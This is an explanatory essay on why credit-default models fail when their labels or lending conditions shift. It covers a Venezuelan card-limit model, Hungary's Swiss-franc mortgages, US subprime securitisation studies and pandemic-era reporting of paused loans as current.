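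| Model | Decisions matched | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals | Total cost (bolívares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 95.6% | 217 | 224 | 834,989 |
| XGBoost | 94.9% | 208 | 301 | 809,661 |

Approving everyone would have matched 74.5% of the decisions. Pestana and Areyan chose XGBoost, which made more mistakes but less costly ones and was easier to explain to regulators. The cost difference was only about $490 over 10,000 decisions.

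The paper describes no adjustment for inflation in these costs, although the data cover five years in which the bolívar lost most of its value. If the bolívar loses nine-tenths of its dollar value between two decisions, the same mistake on a $30 limit counts ten times as much in the second decision. Training would then have unintentionally concentrated on recent decisions, although that may be sensible.

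They also compared the model with 153 new decisions from the first half of October. The committee approved 116 clients and the model approved 120. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81. It is calculated as (P₀ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where P₀ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Pₑ was about 65% here, which implies that the committee and the model disagreed on about ten clients. In one case, a committee member had refused a client mainly for being young. The model, which had no information about age, approved the client.

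The label here is the committee's decision, so a kappa of 0.81 measures agreement with the committee and is only weak evidence about whether clients repay. A model that copied an overcautious committee perfectly would score 1. The cost of a "wrong approval" is also hypothetical, because the committee refused those clients an increase and nobody saw how they would have handled it. To test the committee's decisions, the bank would need to track repayment in real terms after each increase, and ideally grant increases to a few clients whom the committee would refuse.

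A committee's judgement has two advantages as a label in an unstable economy. It is available immediately, whereas repayment takes months to observe. Committee members can also discount a spotless repayment record from years when inflation was wiping out card balances, and a model trained on their decisions could learn to do the same. But the model would learn the discount that suited those years and keep applying it after the committee had changed its mind. The committee now uses the model in its own analysis, so future decisions will partly reflect the model's predictions. High agreement with those decisions would therefore be weaker evidence than the October result.

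### Hungary's Swiss-franc loans

Hungarian households borrowed in Swiss francs after loans in forints became more expensive. According to *Household Debt Revaluation and the Real Economy* (Verner and Gyöngyösi, 2020), the government had subsidised forint mortgages from 2000 but cut the subsidy in early 2004. Foreign banks then offered foreign-currency loans at 4–6%, about five percentage points below the market rate for forint loans. By September 2008, 69% of household debt was in foreign currency, nearly all of it in francs.

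Almost none of these households had income in francs, but the exchange rate had been stable for years and many people expected Hungary to adopt the euro. In a November 2008 survey, 87% of foreign-currency borrowers said they had not expected exchange-rate swings as large as that autumn's.

By 2012, a franc cost 59% more forints than before the crisis, according to *The Foreign Currency Fisher Channel* (Gyöngyösi, Rariga and Verner, 2025). If a household had borrowed 60,000 francs at 150 forints each, its debt would have grown from 9 million forints to 14.3 million, before subtracting repayments. Banks also raised interest rates, and by the end of 2011 payments on the average foreign-currency housing loan were 77% higher than in September 2008. The franc rose partly because investors across Europe wanted a safe currency, which did not raise Hungarian wages. Argentina's UVA, by contrast, follows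 local prices, and wages tend to follow those prices too.

Most borrowers kept up their payments by spending less on other things. Gyöngyösi and colleagues compared franc borrowers with similar forint borrowers, using a household survey and customer data from a large bank. For each additional forint of debt payments, franc borrowers cut everyday spending by 0.92–0.99 forints. Some took work abroad. A lender's records would show these households as good payers but would not show how little more they could afford to pay.

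### Defaults in franc-indebted towns

Verner and Gyöngyösi measured the wider damage by comparing 2,538 municipalities before and after the forint fell. Their basic regression is

yₜ = municipality effect + period effect + β × (foreign-currency share × after 2008),

where y is an outcome such as the default rate, and the share is the part of household debt that was in foreign currency in September 2008. The municipality effect removes permanent differences between places, and the period effect removes changes common to the whole country. What remains, β, shows whether outcomes worsened more where francs were more common.

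Much of the variation in the share came from timing. Borrowers in areas with many domestic bank branches took out loans early, in subsidised forints. Foreign banks later expanded into areas with fewer branches and lent there in francs.

| Outcome | All debt in foreign currency, compared with none | Most exposed quarter of municipalities, compared with the least exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate on housing loans | +5.7 percentage points | +1.1 points |
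| New car registrations | −41% | −10% |
| Unemployment rate | +1.65 points | +0.35 points |

The figures in the first column are extrapolations, because hardly any municipality was close to either extreme. At the average share of 66%, the default estimate accounts for 71% of the rise in Hungary's default rate. House prices also fell further in exposed areas. Employment in those areas fell at firms that sold only within Hungary, while exporters showed no clear loss, which suggests that indebted households were spending less locally.

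The more exposed areas were also poorer and less educated, and might have suffered more in any recession. Controlling for these and other differences cut the default estimate from 9.3 points to 5.7. But default rates in more and less exposed areas had moved together before 2008, and the more exposed areas had not had unusually high unemployment after Russia's 1998 crisis hit Hungarian exports. Franc debt was therefore very probably a major cause, though the 71% figure depends on how well the controls account for the differences between areas.

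Careless lending also contributed to bad loans. Magyar Nemzeti Bank, Hungary's central bank, estimated in its *Report on Financial Stability* (2012) that the bad-loan ratio for foreign-currency housing loans would have been less than half as high if the exchange rate, interest rates and unemployment had not worsened. The ratio would still have risen rapidly because of loose lending standards.

Using data on individual loans, Verner and Gyöngyösi found that people with only forint debt also defaulted more often if their neighbours owed francs. At the average local share of franc debt, the increase was about 1.3 percentage points. A bank that had never lent in francs could therefore lose money because other banks had. Its scoring model would probably have missed the cause, because a borrower's file does not normally record what the neighbours owe.

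Lenders could still be better off with some defaults on franc loans than with full repayment in a falling currency. Had the debts been in forints, full repayment in 2012 would have returned only 63% of their original value in francs (1/1.59). The bad-loan rate on foreign-currency mortgages reached 25%, according to bne IntelliNews' *CJEU ruling on forex loans could open legal Pandora's box in Hungary*. If a quarter of franc borrowers defaulted and repaid only half of what they owed, the lender would recover 87.5% on average. Including the higher interest on forint loans would narrow the gap. Still, by lending in francs, lenders took a larger loss on the loans that defaulted instead of a loss on every loan, and households bore much of the cost.

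### Repayment at a discount, then conversion

In late 2011, the Hungarian government let households repay foreign-currency mortgages early at a fixed, favourable exchange rate. Magyar Nemzeti Bank reported that by February 2012 borrowers had paid 980 billion forints to clear loans worth about 1,350 billion. The banks booked the difference as a loss. About 170,000 contracts closed as fully repaid, although the lenders had recovered only 73% of the loans' market value.

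Borrowers needed savings or a new forint loan to take part, so the scheme mainly removed borrowers who could pay from the loan book. This made the arrears ratio jump in the last quarter of 2011. The ratio would have risen by only 0.3 percentage points if the loan book had stayed the same size. A model trained on these records would correctly learn that people with savings repay, but it would not learn that a borrower who kept paying at the market rate was worth more to the bank.

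Hungary's parliament ended most of the currency risk in November 2014 with a law converting the remaining foreign-currency mortgages into forints. It set the rate at 256.47 forints per franc, according to the Ministry for National Economy's *Law on conversion of forex loans and fair banks enters into force* (2015). For a household that had borrowed at 150 forints per franc, this locked in a 71% increase in the forint value of its remaining debt. The new loans had floating interest rates, which exposed borrowers to interest-rate risk.

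The timing was fortunate because the franc's price jumped in January 2015, when the Swiss central bank stopped holding it down. Bloomberg's *Hungary's Orban Makes World's Best Trade on Swiss Franc Loans* reported, citing Hungary's monetary authority, that the conversion saved households from a 700-billion-forint increase in debt. That increase would have been about a fifth of the 3,300 billion forints converted.

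According to Magyar Nemzeti Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2015), debt payments fell by 20–25% on average because banks had to compensate borrowers for unfair charges and reset their interest rates. But the share of household loans in arrears had hardly changed, because the relief came too late for borrowers who were already years behind. More than 100,000 distressed mortgages might still need a solution.

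Courts are still deciding what some of these borrowers owed. Hungary's supreme court, the Curia, ruled in 2025 that when a contract is void because of an unfair exchange-rate term, courts can restore it under a 2014 settlement law only if the consumer asks for this after being properly informed (*The operative part of uniformity decision no. 10/2025 JPE*).

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Loans denominated in foreign currency* (2026) describes the case of a borrower who took out a 30-year franc mortgage in February 2008. The bank terminated the contract in 2012 for late payment. The borrower wants to keep the contract but remove the term that placed the exchange-rate risk on the consumer. In March 2026, the EU court ruled that the five-year limit for such claims cannot run from the signing date if the borrower could not have known then that the term was unfair. It left the dispute to the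 Hungarian courts. If the borrower wins, the instalments left unpaid before 2012 may turn out to have been larger than what the borrower legally owed.

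## United States, 1997–2009: default models fitted before a change in lending

American mortgage lenders changed how they chose borrowers in the decade before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, and default models fitted on earlier loans became badly inaccurate. The default label kept its meaning throughout, and because inflation was low, a repaid dollar was worth about what the lender had expected. But borrowers who got loans in 2006 defaulted far more often than earlier borrowers with the same credit scores and the same kinds of loan. This was concept drift, as in Argentina, but much of it may have come from lenders' behaviour rather than borrowers' finances.

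### Why lenders stopped checking

Securitisation is the sale of loans to investors, usually in pools of thousands. A bank that sells a mortgage passes most of the risk of default to the buyer. Subprime mortgages are those made to people with poor credit histories. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) report in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that lenders securitised about 30% of new subprime mortgages in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. Buyers could typically return a loan only if the borrower defaulted within three months.

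Investors priced these loans using hard information, which they could verify, such as the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value). A lender can also collect soft information, which takes time and money to find and which an outsider cannot verify. For example, a loan officer may learn that an applicant's job is at risk or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house.

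A simplified version of the study's argument shows when the effort pays. Among applicants who look alike on paper, let q be the share who are bad risks. Checking one applicant costs c. A bad loan costs the lender L on average if the lender keeps it and earns a profit of g if the lender sells it. If the lender sells each loan with probability α, checking is worthwhile when

q × [(1 − α) × L − α × g] > c.

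Suppose q is 20%, L is $20,000, g is $2,000 and c is $1,000. If the lender sells 35% of its loans, checking an applicant saves $2,460 on average, well above the $1,000 cost. If it sells 70%, checking saves only $920, which is less than the cost, so the lender stops checking. The 35% and 70% are roughly the average subprime securitisation rates for 1997–2000 and for 2001 onwards, and the other numbers are invented.

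This can happen even when investors are not naive. In Rajan and colleagues' model, investors expect careless lending and pay less for the loans. The lender still has no reason to check borrowers, because it could not prove to a buyer that it had done so.

Only the lender observes soft information, so the study uses interest rates to detect it. A lender that uses soft information will charge different rates to people with similar scores. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in interest rates on subprime loans in 1997 and 50% in 2006. Rates also converged among borrowers with the same score, fastest at scores below 600, where soft information should matter most. More standardised contracts could have had a similar effect, but the pattern remained after the study controlled for other loan terms becoming more alike.

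### The Lucas critique, applied to a credit score

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people respond to the new policy. For example, past data might show that unemployment falls when inflation rises. If a government then raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms come to expect the higher inflation, and the relation can disappear.

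The same thing can happen to a credit score:

1. A thousand people with a score of 600 apply for loans. Of these, 800 have a 5% risk of default and 200 have a 40% risk. The lender plans to keep its loans, so it interviews everyone and refuses the 200.
2. The records show 800 loans and 40 defaults. A model trained on them learns that a score of 600 means a 5% risk.
3. Investors use the model to price loans, so the lender gets the same price for every borrower with a score of 600.
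4. The lender stops interviewing and lends to all 1,000 applicants. Now 120 of them default, or 12%.
5. The model still predicts 5%.

The applicants are exactly as risky as before. If S is the soft information, the default rate that a model learns is

P(Y = 1 | X, lent) = Σ P(Y = 1 | X, S) × P(S | X, lent),

where the sum runs over the possible values of S. The lender's new policy changes only the last term, the mix of people who get loans. An analyst who could see both X and S would call this covariate shift, while one who sees only X finds concept drift.

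Using the model also helps make it fail, because lenders have no reason to interview borrowers when investors rely on the model's predictions. Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become less reliable once people target it, describes a closely related problem.

More data does not necessarily help. Combining the records from before and after the change gives 160 defaults on 1,800 loans, a rate of 8.9%, which is wrong for both periods. Rajan and colleagues similarly note that longer histories can mix data from different regimes. Retraining only on recent loans would give the correct rate of 12%, until lenders had a reason to start interviewing again.

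### What the early loans failed to predict

Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to about 268,000 securitised subprime loans issued from 1997 to 2000. The label was default within 24 months. The inputs included the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, type of loan and whether the borrower had documented their income and assets. They froze the weights and predicted defaults on later loans. The predicted rates below are the actual rates minus the study's reported average errors.

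| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Share of defaults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 25% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 33% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 42% |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 56% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 70% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 77% |

The model's predicted default risk for loans made in 2004 was about half that for loans made in 2001. One reason is that borrowers' average credit score had risen from 611 to 639. Another may be the fall in market interest rates in the early 2000s. For borrowers with full documentation, each percentage point off a loan's interest rate lowered the predicted odds of default by about 21%, so falling rates would have made loans look safer even if the borrowers were no different. Some of the under-prediction may therefore be unrelated to soft information. In the version published in 2015, Rajan, Seru and Vig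 report that interest rates became a worse predictor of default as securitisation grew.

The errors were largest where a loan officer's private knowledge would have been most useful. Among 2006 loans, the error was about 8 percentage points larger when the credit score was 70 points lower, and about 2 points larger when the loan-to-value ratio was 10 points higher. In a separate test that refitted the model each year on all earlier loans, the error for 2006 was 20.1 points for borrowers with little or no documentation and 9.8 points for those with full documentation. In 2001 and 2002, the errors for the two groups had been almost the same.

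The model also got worse at telling which borrowers would default, and adjusting the intercept would not have fixed this. A measure of how well its predictions explained individual defaults fell from 7% on the original loans to about 3% for 2001 and 1% for 2006.

To check the method, the study repeated the exercise within the early period, using only loans with little or no documentation. Models fitted on loans from before 1999 and before 2000 under-predicted the next year's defaults by about one percentage point, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Predicting a new year was therefore not enough by itself to make the models fail.

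Actual defaults revealed the problem slowly, because the full 24-month results for loans made in 2004 were not available until the end of 2006, and by then the sample had grown by another 1.4 million loans. Early missed payments could have given a faster warning. The rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its default predictions for loans without documentation by about 60% in November 2007.

### House prices and the wider economy

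Falling house prices are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the model also under-predicted defaults on loans made in 2004 or before. A borrower in difficulty can normally sell the house and repay the loan, but not if the house is worth less than the debt. National house prices did not drop below their level of two years earlier until August 2007, and most of those loans had reached the end of their 24 months by then.

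For later loans, Rajan and colleagues added the change in state house prices over the two years after each loan. No lender could have known this change in advance, so the test favors house prices as an explanation for the errors. For 2006 loans, the original error was 25.5 percentage points. Refitting the model on all loans up to 2005 lowered it to 15.1, and adding house prices lowered it to 6.1. House prices therefore explain much of the error for 2006 loans, though state averages may miss steeper falls in particular towns.

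The study also compares borrowers with and without full documentation. The two groups mostly lived in the same places (82% of the postcodes where each type of loan was most common appeared on both lists), so local house prices and unemployment should have affected them similarly. The errors remained larger for borrowers without full documentation even after the study controlled for house prices. Those borrowers may simply have been more vulnerable to a downturn, for instance because some had overstated their incomes. But a careful loan officer might have noticed an overstated income.

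Interest rates at a given credit score converged, which is evidence against another explanation, that cheaper funding led lenders to knowingly accept riskier borrowers. Lenders should have charged those borrowers more, which would have spread rates out.

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that securitisation is the main explanation. They used millions of American mortgages of all kinds issued between 2004 and 2016, including loans that banks kept. They fitted a model on each year's loans and tested it on every other year's, comparing predicted defaults with actual defaults. A model fitted on home-purchase loans from 2006 under-predicted defaults on 2007 loans by 37%. Giving the model the actual later house prices, interest rates and unemployment cut the shortfall to 12%.

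Models also failed after 2008, when the private securitisation market had almost disappeared. Even with perfect economic forecasts, a model fitted on 2009 purchase loans over-predicted defaults on 2015 loans by 42%. Kiefer and Mayock attribute the instability to changes in how borrower information relates to later events such as job losses and falling house prices. A buyer with no down payment is much more likely to default when prices are about to fall than when they are about to rise. Among 2007 loans, borrowing more than 99% of the home's value raised the probability of default by about 18 percentage points compared with borrowing less than 60%. Among 2016 purchase loans, the increase was only 0.9 points. Defaults were rarer overall by 2016, but that explains only part of the drop.

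These results show that default models can fail without a boom in private securitisation, but they do not rule out harm from securitisation before 2007. Lenders also continued to sell many loans to the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac after the crisis. The economy probably explains most of the surge in defaults on 2006 and 2007 loans. Weaker screening better explains the earlier errors and the gap between borrowers with and without full documentation.

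### The dispute over the 620 cut-off

A credit score cut-off of 620 offered a way to test whether securitisation made lenders careless. Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 are almost equally risky, but many in the industry treated them differently. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) argues that investors bought loans more readily when the score was just above the cut-off. If lenders screen less carefully when loans are easy to sell, borrowers just above 620 should default more often than those just below it, despite their slightly better scores.

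Keys and colleagues found that, among securitised subprime loans with little documentation, those that were easier to sell defaulted about 10–25% more often than similar loans that were harder to sell. They compared borrowers with nearly identical credit scores in the same market, so a national fall in house prices cannot easily explain the difference.

The weak point is the assumption that the cut-off at a credit score of 620 came from investors. According to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released research in the 1990s linking about half of defaults to borrowers with scores below 620. Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, argue that lenders adopted the cut-off because the two companies' underwriting guidelines called for closer checks on applicants with low scores. A lender following those guidelines would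 check an applicant at 619 more carefully than one at 621, even if it planned to keep both loans. Defaults would then jump at 620 whether or not securitisation had any effect.

Bubb and Kaufman support this with loans for which screening changed at the cut-off but the chance of securitisation did not. According to Bubb and Kaufman (2011), Keys and colleagues replied that this evidence wrongly pooled loans sold to private investors with loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and that private investors applied the 620 rule only to loans with little documentation. Bubb and Kaufman were not persuaded, and in the published version of their paper they conclude that cut-off rules cannot be used to measure the effect of securitisation on screening.

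Results from studies that do not depend on the cut-off are also mixed. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, found that screening of subprime borrowers with little documentation changed with both the securitisation rate and the time it took to sell a loan. Elul (2015), in *Securitization and Mortgage Default*, compared privately securitised loans with similar loans that lenders had not securitised. Among prime adjustable-rate mortgages, the securitised loans became delinquent at a 30% higher rate. In the baseline estimates for subprime loans, however, the securitised ones defaulted less often, which counts against the theory that securitisation weakened screening, because that theory is based mainly on subprime lending.

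On either account, a scoring model that treats every extra point as a sign of lower risk could rank borrowers around 620 in the wrong order. If lenders investigate applicants at 619 but not at 621, the borrowers who get loans at 619 can be safer than those at 621. If lenders moved the cut-off to 640, the same problem would appear there, even with the same applicants.

### Would a more powerful model have done better?

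Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a widely used American credit score with their own machine-learning model, using quarterly credit files for a million households from 2004 to 2015. Their model averages the predictions of a large set of decision trees and a deep neural network, which passes the data through many layers of simple calculations. It uses 79 pieces of information from the credit file to predict the conventional 90-day label over two years.

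The model's average AUROC was about 0.91, against 0.85 for the credit score. Both figures include people who were already seriously late, most of whom stay late and are easy to predict. The score's ranking of borrowers weakened only slightly around the crisis, while American households went through the worst wave of defaults in decades. The paper's introduction dates the drop to 2007–2009, but its detailed results put it in early 2011, when the score's AUROC fell from just above 0.85 to about 0.845.

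The improvement was clearest for borrowers with middling and low credit scores. Albanesi and Vamossy sorted people into the industry's five risk bands by credit score and again by their model, and 41% landed in different bands. The model's bands matched actual defaults more closely. Among people in the subprime band by credit score, 48% of those the model also placed there defaulted, compared with 17% of those it placed in the next safer band. The model gave more weight than the score did to how much people owed and less to how long they had been borrowing.

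Scores also missed some risk among people who looked safe. Albanesi and Vamossy cite earlier work showing that mortgage delinquencies rose markedly among borrowers with high scores during the crisis. But Mian and Sufi (2015), in *Household Debt and Defaults from 2000 to 2010*, found that the top 40% of borrowers by initial score never accounted for more than 15% of total delinquencies, even in 2009.

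It is harder to say whether the machine-learning model would have stayed accurate after a change in lending. Albanesi and Vamossy refitted it every quarter, using data from two years before the quarter they were predicting. Its steady AUROC was therefore measured across a series of models, each trained on fairly recent behaviour, while the Rajan study tested one model with fixed weights. The credit score's formula is secret, so some of the difference in performance could come from more frequent refitting rather than a better algorithm.

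Kiefer and Mayock's results are less encouraging for machine learning. Their random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, usually predicted the number of defaults less accurately than logistic regression did. This is compatible with Albanesi and Vamossy's results, which mainly measure how well a model ranks borrowers by risk rather than how well it predicts the overall level of defaults. Albanesi and Vamossy do report predicted default rates within five percentage points of the actual rates in every risk band, but these are averages over 2006–2016, so predictions that were too low in some years could have offset predictions that were too high in others. A flexible algorithm can find patterns in a credit file that a simpler one misses, but it still lacks any information the loan officer didn't ask for.

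## Pandemic payment holidays: unpaid loans recorded as current

During the subprime boom, missed mortgage payments still appeared as missed in borrowers' credit files. In March 2020, Congress changed this for people affected by the Covid-19 pandemic. The Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security Act (CARES Act) required lenders that agreed to pause a borrower's payments to keep reporting the loan as current. The main change was in how loans were recorded rather than in the value of a repaid dollar. Unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to almost 15% in April, yet the typical student-loan borrower ended the year with a higher credit score.

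### How the rule changed a borrower's record

The U.S. Code required lenders to report a loan as current if they had granted the borrower an "accommodation" and the borrower made whatever payments it required, which could be none. An accommodation was any relief for a consumer affected by the pandemic, such as deferring payments or modifying the contract. The rule covered relief granted from 31 January 2020 until 120 days after the national emergency ended. If a loan was already 30 days late, the lender kept reporting it as 30 days late until the borrower caught up. The rule excluded debts that the lender had already written off.

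Suppose a borrower pays $300 on a car loan on the first of each month. She loses her job in March 2020, and the lender agrees to defer her payments from April to September.

| End of month | Due under the original contract | Paid | Status without the agreement | Status reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | $300 | $300 | current | current |
| April | $300 | $0 | 29 days late | current |
| May | $300 | $0 | 60 days late | current |
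| June | $300 | $0 | 90 days late | current |
| September | $300 | $0 | 182 days late | current |

Without the agreement, she would have met the usual definition of default by the end of June. Her file instead shows every month as "current" and never lists the $1,800 she did not pay as overdue. If she starts paying again in October, a model builder using a two-year window will label her a good payer, the same label given to a neighbour who paid $300 every month.

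The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders in its *Consumer Reporting FAQs Related to the CARES Act and COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) that, after a payment pause ended, they could not report the borrower as late for the paused months. Lenders might also have to change the scheduled payment and the amount past due to match the "current" status. Adding a comment code to show that the loan was in forbearance (an agreed pause or reduction in payments) was not enough on its own.

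The law required lenders to grant relief on only two kinds of loan. Borrowers with federally backed mortgages had to request it and declare a hardship, while those with federally held student loans got it automatically. Liberty Street Economics reported in August 2020 that 63% of American borrowers had neither a mortgage nor a student loan, so any relief was up to their lenders. The National Consumer Law Center's *Enforcing CARES Act Credit Reporting Protections* reports that even mortgage borrowers had trouble reaching overwhelmed servicers, the companies that collect payments. Two borrowers who missed the same payment for the same reason could therefore get different labels if only one reached the servicer.

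### Student loans without late payments

Student loans are the longest-running example. In early 2020, about 44.6 million Americans owed roughly $1.6 trillion in student loans, most of it to the federal government. Congress suspended payments on federally held loans until September 2020, and repeated extensions lengthened the pause to 43 months. Recorded delinquency fell below 1%, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025).

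The general rule only froze the status of late accounts, but in 2020 the government marked delinquent student loans as current, and in late 2022 its Fresh Start program did the same for loans in default. Liberty Street Economics' *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025) reports that the median score of borrowers who had been delinquent but not in default in 2019 rose from 501 to 575 during 2020. For borrowers who had been in default, the median rose from 564 to 608 in the year around Fresh Start. Scores barely changed for borrowers who had been paying on time.

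The median credit score among all student-loan borrowers rose by 11 points in 2020. The share with a score below 620, the usual subprime range, fell from 36.3% in 2019 to 28.3% in 2024. Some borrowers had worked their way out of default, but many of the gains came from unpaid loans being relabelled as current and from negative marks on credit records getting older.

The new labels also affected lenders that had never paused a loan, because other companies' models use credit scores as an input. A car lender in 2021 would have seen a score of 575 for a typical borrower who had scored 501 two years earlier, even though the borrower had made no extra student-loan payments. A paper co-authored by the Duke University economist Michael Dinerstein found that the pause allowed borrowers to take on other debts, such as mortgages and credit cards, according to Press Enterprise. Better scores may have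 helped them get that credit, but having several hundred dollars a month to spare would also have helped.

Interest also stopped, so a $30,000 balance in March 2020 was still $30,000 in September 2023, when American consumer prices were about 19% higher. The government had lost about 16% of the loan's real value, even if the borrower went on to repay every dollar. This loss is small by Argentine standards, but the label also omits it.

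Payments fell due again in October 2023. For another year, known as the on-ramp, missed payments still did not reach credit reports, and the Education Department reset loans to current once they were more than 90 days late. Unlike during the pause, borrowers owed a payment each month, and many did not make it.

Liberty Street Economics estimated how many loans were late by combining credit files with government records of late loans. This "shadow" delinquency rate was near 14% of balances in 2019. By September 2024 it was 15.6%, or more than $250 billion owed by 9.7 million people, while the usual rate, based on credit reports, was less than 1%. The shadow rate includes loans at least 30 days late, and the usual rate includes only those at least 90 days late. That explains only part of the difference, since the usual rate was above 10% before the pandemic.

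### The return of late payments

Late student-loan payments began appearing on credit reports in the first quarter of 2025. The table shows the share of balances at least 90 days late and the share that became that late over the previous four quarters. The figures come from the New York Fed's *Quarterly Report on Household Debt and Credit* (2026), the bank's press releases, KSL's *US household credit troubles ticked up at end of 2025*, and Farrington's *New York Fed* (2026), an article for a personal-finance site.

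| Quarter | Balances 90 or more days late | Newly 90 days late over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | under 1% | 0.7% |
| Q1 2025 | nearly 8% | 8.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 9.4% | 14.3% |
| Q4 2025 | 9.6% | 16.2% |
| Q1 2026 | 10.3% | 10.9% |
| Q2 2026 | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| Q3 2026 | 10.9% | 7.7% |

The yearly total in the last column fell sharply in 2026, mainly because it no longer included the two quarters when the backlog from the reporting gap reached the credit files. According to the New York Fed, that total had reached 12.9% by the second quarter of 2025. Subtracting each total from the next gives rough quarterly figures. About 7–8% of balances became seriously late in the first quarter of 2025 and about 5% in the second. The figure has been between about 1% and 3% in every quarter since then, with no clear trend.

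The credit scores of the 5.6 million newly delinquent borrowers fell at once. The average drop was 74 points for the 3.2 million whose scores were already below 620, 140 points for the 2 million with scores between 620 and 719, and 177 points for the 400,000 with higher scores. Many of these borrowers had stopped paying months before their scores fell.

A federal student loan defaults after 270 days of missed payments, so new defaults did not appear until the end of 2025. Liberty Street Economics' *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026) counts about 1 million in the last quarter of 2025 and 2.6 million in the first quarter of 2026. Another 7 million borrowers were in forbearance throughout and could not fall behind, because they were enrolled in SAVE, a repayment plan that litigation had halted. Few of them had started paying again by spring 2026, and the economists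 warned that a second wave of defaults could follow when they do.

The gap also makes the new defaulters hard to compare with earlier ones. Their average age was 38.9, compared with 36.4 before the pandemic. Someone who would have defaulted in 2021 could not do so until 2025, when they were four years older. A model given the borrower's age might learn that older people had become riskier when their defaults had only been recorded later. The economists think some of the change is real, because the proportion of defaulters over 50 rose by more than a four-year delay would produce.

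### What a model would learn from these years

A lender that added local unemployment to its model and trained it on 2020 records could have found that job losses appeared to reduce defaults. Places with more layoffs probably had more paused loans, and a paused loan could not become 90 days late. The model would then have lowered its risk estimates in the next recession, whether or not anyone paused payments.

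The rule accounted for only part of the period's low default rates. National Association of Home Builders' *Delinquency Rates Normalize While Credit Card and Student Loan Stress Worsens* (2026) attributes them to both forbearance and fiscal support. Government cheques helped people pay their bills, so part of the fall in defaults was a real change in behaviour, though it was unlikely to last once the cheques stopped. Lenders also eased their standards for some products, such as credit cards, according to Derby's *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter* (2026). More new cards went to people with lower incomes and credit scores, and card delinquencies rose sharply between 2022 and 2024. The timing is consistent with lenders having relied too much on records that made borrowers look safer than they were, but lenders may also have knowingly taken more risk.

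Noriega, Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *From Crisis to Algorithm*, studied a similar problem in Peru, where the government guaranteed many small-business loans during the pandemic. Unlike a payment pause, a guarantee leaves the default on record but reduces the lender's loss. If a borrower defaults on the full 100 owed and the state covers 90% of the loss, the loan is labeled "defaulted" but the lender recovers 90.

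The study used more than 8.2 million monthly records, covering about 367,000 loans from one Peruvian lender. Its models classified borrowers as good or bad payers from their days in arrears. The researchers trained 14 kinds of model with and without data on Covid-19 cases and deaths, and repeated the exercise after removing the government-backed loans. These are some of the AUROC scores for loans to all sectors:

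| Model | All loans | All loans, with Covid data | No government-backed loans | No government-backed loans, with Covid data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.808 | 0.811 | 0.804 | 0.806 |
| Random forest | 0.817 | 0.812 | 0.795 | 0.788 |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.728 | 0.741 | 0.729 | 0.742 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.672 | 0.685 | 0.661 | 0.672 |

Noriega and colleagues conclude that external data significantly improve predictions, and that deaths, shifted by one period to allow for delay, are the strongest single predictor. But the gains in ranking are small, and the random forest got slightly worse. Some larger gains in accuracy mean little. In one test on the sectors with most of the loans, a neural network's accuracy rose from 57% to 71% while its AUROC stayed near 0.5, which is no better than chance.

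Removing the government-backed loans hardly changed the results for most of these models, but this is weak evidence that the labels were sound. The researchers acknowledge that lenders may have under-reported arrears during government interventions, yet they trained and tested their models on labels from the same period. If the training and test data both count borrowers with paused payments as good payers, a model that repeats the error scores well. The researchers also infer that guarantees protected borrowers from default, but the scores cannot establish this because they measure how well a model predicts, not how many borrowers defaulted.

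### Promises to pay as a substitute

When repayment records become unreliable, a lender can look for another sign of whether a borrower will pay, such as a promise to pay. Collections staff routinely ask late customers for these promises, and lenders record the answers. The conference abstract *Enhancing Collection Scoring Model during Turbulent Economic Environment* describes an attempt to use them when customers who had always been reliable began to behave differently.

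Staff had not contacted every customer, so the lender first trained a model to predict from a customer's profile and payment history whether they would promise to pay. This model was right 82% of the time. The lender then estimated every customer's likelihood of promising and added the estimate to its main collections model. The abstract reports a 15% increase in AUROC. Among customers predicted to repay, the share who did so rose by 20 percentage points.

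The project used promises as an input, and the main model still learned from actual repayments, even though the full title includes the phrase "proxy repayment target". The method therefore needs a working repayment label. The abstract gives no sample size, and 82% accuracy would be unimpressive if, for example, 80% of customers promised to pay.

During a payment pause, a lender could use customers' promises to pay as the label. Suppose that before the pandemic 70% of customers who promised to pay did so, compared with 20% of those who refused. The lender could then label each customer with a 70% or 20% probability of repaying, in place of the missing outcome. But those percentages may not hold during the pause, because a customer who has just lost a job may promise in good faith and be unable to pay, and one who knows nothing is due may see no reason to promise.

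Payments on other debts are another possible substitute. By early 2026, 56% of the new student-loan defaulters who had credit cards were behind on at least one, and nearly 40% of those with car loans were behind on them. In 2020, though, a lender checking their other debts would have been reassured, since the same people were doing slightly better on them than before, perhaps because the pause had freed up money.

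### Was "current" the wrong label?

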